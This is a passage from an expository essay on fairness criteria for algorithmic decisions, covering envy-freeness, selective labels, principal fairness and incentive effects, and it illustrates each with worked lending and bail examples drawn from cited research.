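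This standard applies to people's prospects before the outcomes are known. Afterward, the 14 borrowers who defaulted would rather have been refused, and the 26 good applicants who were refused would rather have had a loan. The lender can't prevent this envy without knowing in advance who will repay.

Hossain and colleagues propose a weaker standard for groups. Group 2 doesn't envy group 1 if its members do at least as well on average with their own outcomes as they would with outcomes drawn at random from group 1. If a loan is worth 1 to everyone, group 2 does envy group 1, because its members would get a loan 68% of the time instead of 50%. In that case, neither group envies the other exactly when both get loans at the same rate, which is statistical parity.

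The applicants' actual table gives a different result, in which neither group envies the other. A loan to a random member of group 2 is worth 1 on average, so group 1's outcomes would be worth 0.68 × 1 = 0.68 to group 2, which now gets 3.20. Group 2's outcomes would be worth 0.5 × 6.40 = 3.20 to group 1, which now gets 6.08. Each group does better now because the lender chooses people with good prospects instead of drawing at random.

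Averaging within a group also puts the members' utilities on a common scale, which is part of the problem that envy-freeness was meant to avoid. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that economists who study fair division usually avoid such averages, but think they are easier to justify in machine learning, where utility can often mean a sum of money or the chance of getting a preferred outcome.

Other researchers ask whether a group would prefer the *rule* that the decision-maker applies to another group. Hossain and colleagues object that this test is easy to cheat. A lender could give group 1 a rule that accepts everyone except people who appear from their files to belong to group 2. Members of group 2 would gain nothing by switching to this rule, so they would not envy group 1 even if the lender refused them all. An auditor would also need access to the rules, which companies often keep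 secret, whereas Hossain and colleagues' own test needs only the decisions and the utilities.

*Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* (Cai, Khalili and Zhang, 2025) uses a rule-based version of the test, with accuracy in place of utility. Each group's prediction model must make no more errors for that group than another group's model or a single model for everyone would. The method can find suitable groups in the data without knowing anyone's race or sex. But accuracy is a poor substitute for what applicants care about. For example, accepting the 32 people in group 1 who have an even chance of repaying is as accurate as rejecting them, even though they would gain from the loans.

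Envy-freeness also allows people to benefit unequally. Suppose a default lowers the utility of people in group 2 by 40 instead of 8. Group 2 would then gain nothing on average from the lender's loans, while group 1 would still average 6.08. Group 2 would have no envy, because more loans would only make it worse off. Sen was concerned with such cases. Ordinary judgements of fairness also seem to depend on how much people benefit. According to *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, several experiments found that equal utility helps predict whether people regard a division as fair, often better than the absence of envy does.

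## What if the decision changes the outcome or hides it?

The four-outcome table assumes that each applicant either would or would not repay, whatever the lender decides, and the running example gives the answer for all 200 applicants. A real lender would see whether the 118 people it accepted repaid, but not whether the 82 it refused would have. In other settings, the decision affects the outcome, or people change their behaviour because they know how they will be judged.

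### Outcomes that nobody sees

Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), where "label" means a known outcome, as it does in machine learning. Their example is bail, where a court never learns whether a detained defendant would have returned for trial if released.

The fictional lender could work out the figures below from its own records. One end of each range assumes that everyone it refused would have repaid, and the other assumes that they all would have defaulted.

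| Quantity | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | 68% | 50% |
| Repaid, among those accepted | 94% | 80% |
| Average utility | 6.08 | 3.20 |
| Base rate | 64% to 96% | 40% to 90% |
| Acceptance rate among the good | 67% to 100% | 44% to 100% |
| Acceptance rate among the bad | 11% to 100% | 17% to 100% |

The lender can check statistical parity, which, as *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) notes, doesn't depend on outcomes, and predictive parity, which concerns only accepted people. It can't check equal opportunity or equalized odds. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) notes more generally that, without added assumptions, data like these don't determine any measure that conditions on the true outcome.

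The utility gap is still exactly 2.88, because a rejection is worth 0 whether the applicant is good or bad. If good applicants had 5 more utility with or without a loan, the gap could be anywhere from 1.58 to 5.68, so the lender would still know that group 2 was worse off. But if utility measured only the loss from wrong decisions, the gap could be anywhere from −2.72 to 5.48, and the lender couldn't tell which group was worse off. The missing outcomes therefore matter only to the extent that the utility of a rejection depends on them.

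For some rejected people, there may be no fact about what would have happened if they had been accepted. Whether a rejected student would have graduated could depend on which teachers she would have had and whether she would have fallen ill. In that case, it makes more sense to give rejection a single value, as in Fadina and Schmidt's reduced setting.

A lender that wants to change its rule has a different problem, because it doesn't know whether the people it refused would have repaid. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls advising a microlending company that wanted to know whether software could improve on its loan officers. Repayment records showed whether the software was right to reject people the officers had approved, but there were no such records for people the officers had refused, since they never received loans. The fictional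 lender can likewise calculate exactly what it would lose by refusing some of its present borrowers. But if it has no information about the 18 people it would add under statistical parity, adding them could change total utility by anything from −144 to +180. The loss of 36 calculated earlier depends on the estimate that a third of them would repay.

D'Amour adds that the errors a lender sees mostly hurt the lender, while the errors it can't see mostly hurt applicants. A lender that learns only from its records will therefore notice bad loans more readily than unfair refusals.

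Lenders can't see whether refused applicants would have repaid, so they often predict it from similar people who got loans. Suppose 40 applicants have identical files, a loan officer approves 20 of them after an interview, and 16 of those repay. The lender would then predict an 80% repayment rate for the other 20, which is too high if the interviews helped the officer pick out better borrowers. A lender that follows a strict cut-off refuses everyone with certain kinds of file, so it has no similar borrowers on which to base a prediction.

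Some conclusions can be drawn without knowing the missing outcomes. In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) measure accuracy by the share of wrong decisions and fairness by the difference in acceptance rates. They give a test for whether a decision rule could be on the frontier between the two. If the rule can't be on the frontier, they construct an alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes would have been. This could help a court looking for a less discriminatory alternative, though they haven't yet applied the method to real decisions.

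The best remedy is an experiment. Suppose the lender takes another 200 people like those in group 2 and randomly assigns half to its present rule and half to a looser one. It should see about 40 repaid loans and 10 defaults under the present rule, and about 46 repaid loans and 22 defaults under the looser one. Randomization makes the two halves alike, so six more repaid loans must mean that the looser rule refuses about six fewer good applicants, and 12 more defaults must mean that it refuses about 12 fewer bad ones. The lender then knows how all four outcome shares change, and therefore how average utility changes under any table of utilities, without learning the base rate. D'Amour explains a theorem by Ben-Michael and colleagues that uses this fact to compare officials who have an AI system's advice with officials who don't.

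So the utility framework still works with selective labels, and in the running example it does better than equal opportunity. If the value of a rejection depends on the state, though, the lender can't give a single number for the gap.

### When the decision causes the outcome

Savage's theory requires states that the decision can't affect, such as whether an applicant would repay if she got the loan. Whether a defendant will commit another crime is not such a state, because courts detain people to prevent crimes, and time in jail can also lead someone into crime.

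*Principal Fairness for Human and Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Imai and Jiang, 2020) therefore classifies people by what they would do under each decision. With two decisions, there are four types. The table uses an invented example with 1,000 inmates from *Generalizing Group Fairness in Machine Learning via Utilities* (Blandin and Kash, 2023), the published version of *Fairness Through Counterfactual Utilities*.

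| Type | Reoffends if released | Reoffends if detained | Minority: detained / released | Majority: detained / released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | No | No | 40 / 160 | 40 / 160 |
| Preventable | Yes | No | 80 / 10 | 80 / 80 |
| Backlash | No | Yes | 40 / 20 | 20 / 20 |
| Dangerous | Yes | Yes | 120 / 30 | 80 / 20 |

Suppose an auditor applies equal opportunity and counts as good everyone who in fact doesn't reoffend. Each group has 300 such people, and the judge released 180 of them in each, so the rule holds. But the judge also detained 40 backlash inmates in the minority and only 20 in the majority. Because detention caused them to reoffend, the auditor doesn't count them as good people wrongly detained. Blandin and Kash call this a self-fulfilling prophecy.

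Their solution is to ask what each decision *would* bring about. They give each person a benefit, W, and the decision-maker a cost, and set a minimum benefit, m, and a maximum cost that count as good outcomes for each side. A person is qualified if some available decision rule would produce a good outcome for both. Their version of equal opportunity requires

P(W ≥ m | qualified, group 1) = P(W ≥ m | qualified, group 2).

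Their version of statistical parity is the same without the word "qualified". They also allow a version that compares average benefits, as the running example does. They consider both versions workable, though a few extreme cases might dominate an average. They mostly use the minimum because it is easier to compare with the usual definitions.

In the detention case, inmates want to be released and the judge wants no new crime, so the qualified inmates are the safe and backlash ones, whether or not the judge released them. The judge released 180 of 260 qualified inmates in the minority (69%) and 180 of 240 in the majority (75%), so the new rule detects the disparity that the old one missed.

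For an ordinary loan, this changes little if a good outcome means a gain for the applicant and no loss for the lender, because the qualified applicants are then exactly those who would repay. But if the minimum for a good outcome is 0 for both sides, a refusal meets it, so everyone is qualified. The rule then compares the share of each group that the lender didn't harm, which is 96% in group 1 and 90% in group 2.

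The new definition matters more when a lender makes a series of decisions. In another of Blandin and Kash's examples, people apply for two loans, one after the other. "Prime" applicants repay the first with probability 0.7 and the second with probability 0.8, while "subprime" applicants have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.7. Two thirds of the minority are subprime, compared with one third of the majority. A lender could refuse subprime applicants the first loan and give them the second, which is worth 1.1 to them and brings the lender 4.1 in total. Blandin and Kash set the minimums at 1 for applicants and 4 for the lender, so everyone is qualified. A lender that serves only prime applicants is therefore unfair, though it may seem to treat equally qualified people equally, because only a third of the minority get a good outcome, compared with two thirds of the majority. However, because the definition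 uses cut-offs, a very small difference can reverse this result. If the lender's minimum were 4.2 instead of 4, no subprime applicant would be qualified and the same lender would be perfectly fair.

### Experiments with credit and voting districts

Blandin and Kash tested six prediction programs on the German credit data and compared men with women. They used the costs that Elkan criticized (5 for a default and 1 for refusing a good applicant) as losses for both the bank and applicants. Programs that were fairer by the usual measures, statistical parity and equal opportunity, seemed to cost more, but those that were fairer by the researchers' own measure cost less. Blandin and Kash concluded that no trade-off was necessary.

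This conclusion is weaker than it looks, because the experiment counted every outcome except default as good. A bank that refused everyone would get a perfect fairness score. At the costs used here, the total is 700 for refusing all 1,000 applicants and 1,500 for accepting them all, so making fewer loans tends to improve both the fairness score and the cost score. The fictional lender's acceptance rates have a ratio of 0.74 (50% to 68%), but its rates of avoiding default have a ratio of 0.94 (90% to 96%). The experiment still shows that changing which outcomes count as good can reverse a finding about the cost of fairness.

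Blandin and Kash make a similar point with two maps of Chicago's 50 voting districts, using three definitions of a good district. The first requires a balanced racial mix, the second requires a resident's own race to be a majority, and the third requires it to be a likely majority of *voters*. In one district on a map that the city rejected, Hispanic people are 52.6% of voting-age citizens but would cast at most about 49% of the votes at the turnout rates Blandin and Kash use. They consider it an advantage of their framework that people have to argue openly about which outcome matters.

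### Equal treatment of each type

Imai and Jiang's rule, principal fairness, requires equal decision rates across groups within each of the four types. People of the same type who get the same decision have the same outcome, so if the groups share a utility table, the rule also equalizes average utility across groups within each type. It makes a person's type the claim differentiator.

Imai and Jiang give an example in which a judge detains 20% of safe people, 50% of preventable and backlash people, and 80% of dangerous people in both groups, so principal fairness holds. But statistical parity, predictive parity and equalized odds all fail. Among people who commit a new crime, for instance, the judge detained 60% of one group and 50% of the other, because the first group contains more dangerous people. If both groups had the same mixture of types, principal fairness would guarantee the other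 three rules.

Blandin and Kash object that some of these comparisons are irrelevant because releasing a dangerous person is a bad outcome anyway. But dangerous people have an interest in liberty too. If a judge detained nearly all dangerous people in one group and few in the other, the first group could reasonably complain, especially since detention wouldn't prevent their crimes.

Imai and Jiang's example does not satisfy Blandin and Kash's version of equal opportunity, although Blandin and Kash also say that it does. The judge releases 150 of the 210 safe and backlash people in one group (71%) and 180 of 240 in the other (75%). Combining the two types brings back the problem of unequal mixtures, because the judge releases safe people more often and the first group has fewer of them.

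The main difficulty with types is that nobody can observe them, since each person is either detained or released. Imai and Jiang show how to estimate them under two assumptions. The records must contain everything relevant that the judge used, and detention must never cause a crime. Suppose that 40% of a group would reoffend if the court released everyone, and 15% if it detained everyone. Under the second assumption, the group must be 60% safe, 25% preventable and 15% dangerous. Without it, the group could also be 55% safe, 30% preventable, 10% dangerous and 5% backlash, which gives the same two crime rates. The assumption therefore excludes the backlash type, the people who made the self-fulfilling prophecy possible.

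Randomized trials can replace the assumption about the judge's records. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes how to test whether giving judges a risk score makes their decisions fairer. For each type, the test compares the largest difference between groups when judges have the score with the largest difference when they don't.

The utility framework can handle all this if the table has eight outcomes instead of four, one for each decision and type. A safe person in jail loses time, while a backlash inmate also becomes an offender, so their utilities should differ. The decision-maker's formula changes too. A court that wants to prevent harm should detain someone only if

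(probability of preventable − probability of backlash) × harm from a crime > harm from detention.

A high risk of reoffending isn't enough to show that a decision will change the outcome, because someone who is certain to reoffend will do so whatever the decision. This is easy to fix in theory, but the fix requires evidence about the effects of decisions, which a record of past crimes doesn't provide.

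### People who respond to the rule

Types still assume that people's behaviour under each decision is settled in advance. But people may pay their taxes, save money or stay out of crime partly because of how an institution will judge them. In Jung, Kannan and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Prediction with Endogenous Behavior*, crime is a choice of this kind. Groups differ in their alternatives to crime, such as access to legal jobs. Each person weighs the gain from a crime against the *extra* risk of punishment it brings, which is

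(chance of punishment if guilty) − (chance of punishment if innocent).

A court that wants to minimize crime should make this difference as large as possible in each group. It does so by punishing people whenever the evidence against them is more common among the guilty than the innocent. If the evidence depends only on guilt, this rule is the same for every group, so the error rates are equal too. The court then satisfies equalized odds even if its only aim is deterrence.

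The best rule does not apply the same threshold to everyone's probability of guilt. That probability depends partly on the group's crime rate, which no individual controls, so using it weakens the link between behaviour and punishment. A lender can make the same mistake. Suppose careful people repay and careless people default, and the lender receives a good credit report on 80% of the careful and 20% of the careless. If 80% of group 1 and 50% of group 2 are careful, a person with a bad report has a 1/2 chance of repaying in group 1 and 1/5 in group 2. A lender with a threshold of 0.4 would lend to everyone in group 1, whatever their report, giving them no reason to earn a good one.

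This argument depends on acceptance being worth the same to careful and careless people, as avoiding jail is to the guilty and the innocent. In the applicants' table, the values differ because a default hurts the borrower. If the lender accepts a fraction *a* of careful people and a fraction *b* of careless ones, being careful is worth 10*a* + 8*b* more than being careless. This is 9.6 under the present decisions and would rise to 18 if everyone got a loan. The rule that most encourages care would still treat both groups alike, but it would lend to everybody, which the lender wouldn't want.

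Even within criminal justice, equal error rates may allow more crime than unequal ones would if the evidence is more reliable for one group, because the court can deter that group more effectively. The court in the model cares only about the crime rate. If it also cared about not jailing innocent people, the best rule would depend on how many innocent people each group contains, so it could again differ between groups.

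Jung and colleagues think a regulator could test for equal error rates more easily than for equal thresholds, because it wouldn't need to identify the marginal person. But the regulator would need to know who was actually guilty, and in lending, it would face the problem of missing outcomes described above.

### Different stakes for different groups

Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, let the decision-maker also choose how much a favourable decision is worth to each group, for example by changing a fine or a benefit. They call this value the *stakes*. Good behaviour has a cost that varies from person to person, and someone behaves well if

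cost ≤ stakes × (a − b),

where a and b are again the acceptance rates among the good and the bad. The base rate is then the share of the group whose cost is low enough, so it results from the rule instead of being a fact about the group.

This offers a way around the impossibility results, which apply only when base rates differ. The decision-maker first randomizes some decisions so that a and b are the same for both groups, even if the evidence is better for one of them, and then adjusts the stakes until the base rates are equal. Penn and Patty prove that this always makes equalized odds and predictive parity hold together, without discouraging good behaviour in either group. However, the same decision may then have different consequences for different groups.

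Whether the stakes have to differ depends on how costs are spread within the groups. Penn and Patty illustrate this with bell curves.

| Costs in the two groups | Well-behaved without incentives | Stakes | Well-behaved with these stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always higher in the second group | 50% and 16% | Zero for the first group, positive for the second | 50% and 50% |
| Higher on average in the second group, but more varied in the first | 50% and 16% | Equal and high | 84% and 84% |
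| Lower on average in the second group, but more varied in the first | 50% and 84% | Equal and *negative* | 16% and 16% |

In the last row, the "favourable" decision is a penalty. Good behaviour makes people more likely to receive it, so most stop behaving well. This is levelling down in behaviour, even though every familiar rate is equal. The rates are also equal in the first row, but there the favourable decision is worth something only to the second group. The decision-maker could avoid that by raising the stakes for both groups, as long as the stakes stayed higher for the second.

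Equal utility may require unequal stakes. Suppose being careful costs every member of group 2 3 more than a comparable member of group 1, and that this explains the difference in base rates. The lender could offset the extra cost by making a repaid loan worth 13.75 to group 2 instead of 10, perhaps through lower interest. With a still at 0.8, being careful would bring them 0.8 × 3.75 = 3 more, so 80% of them would repay, as in group 1. Group 2's average from loans would rise to 8.48, which is 2.40 above group 1's. But the extra cost of being careful, 3 for 80% of its members, also averages 2.40 per person, so the groups would be equal after subtracting the cost of being careful. The lender would also profit if the discount cost it less than about 1.03 per repaid loan.

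The example depends on knowing why the base rates differ. Penn and Patty don't recommend unequal stakes in general, but they point out that institutions already use them in means-tested benefits and in fines that rise with income. Their model suits continuing choices like paying tax, not medical conditions or past crimes, which no incentive can change. Where the model applies, the utilities remain useful, but the lender can no longer treat success probabilities as fixed when it sets a threshold or calculates what fairness costs. It must predict how people will respond to each rule, including what they will spend to qualify.
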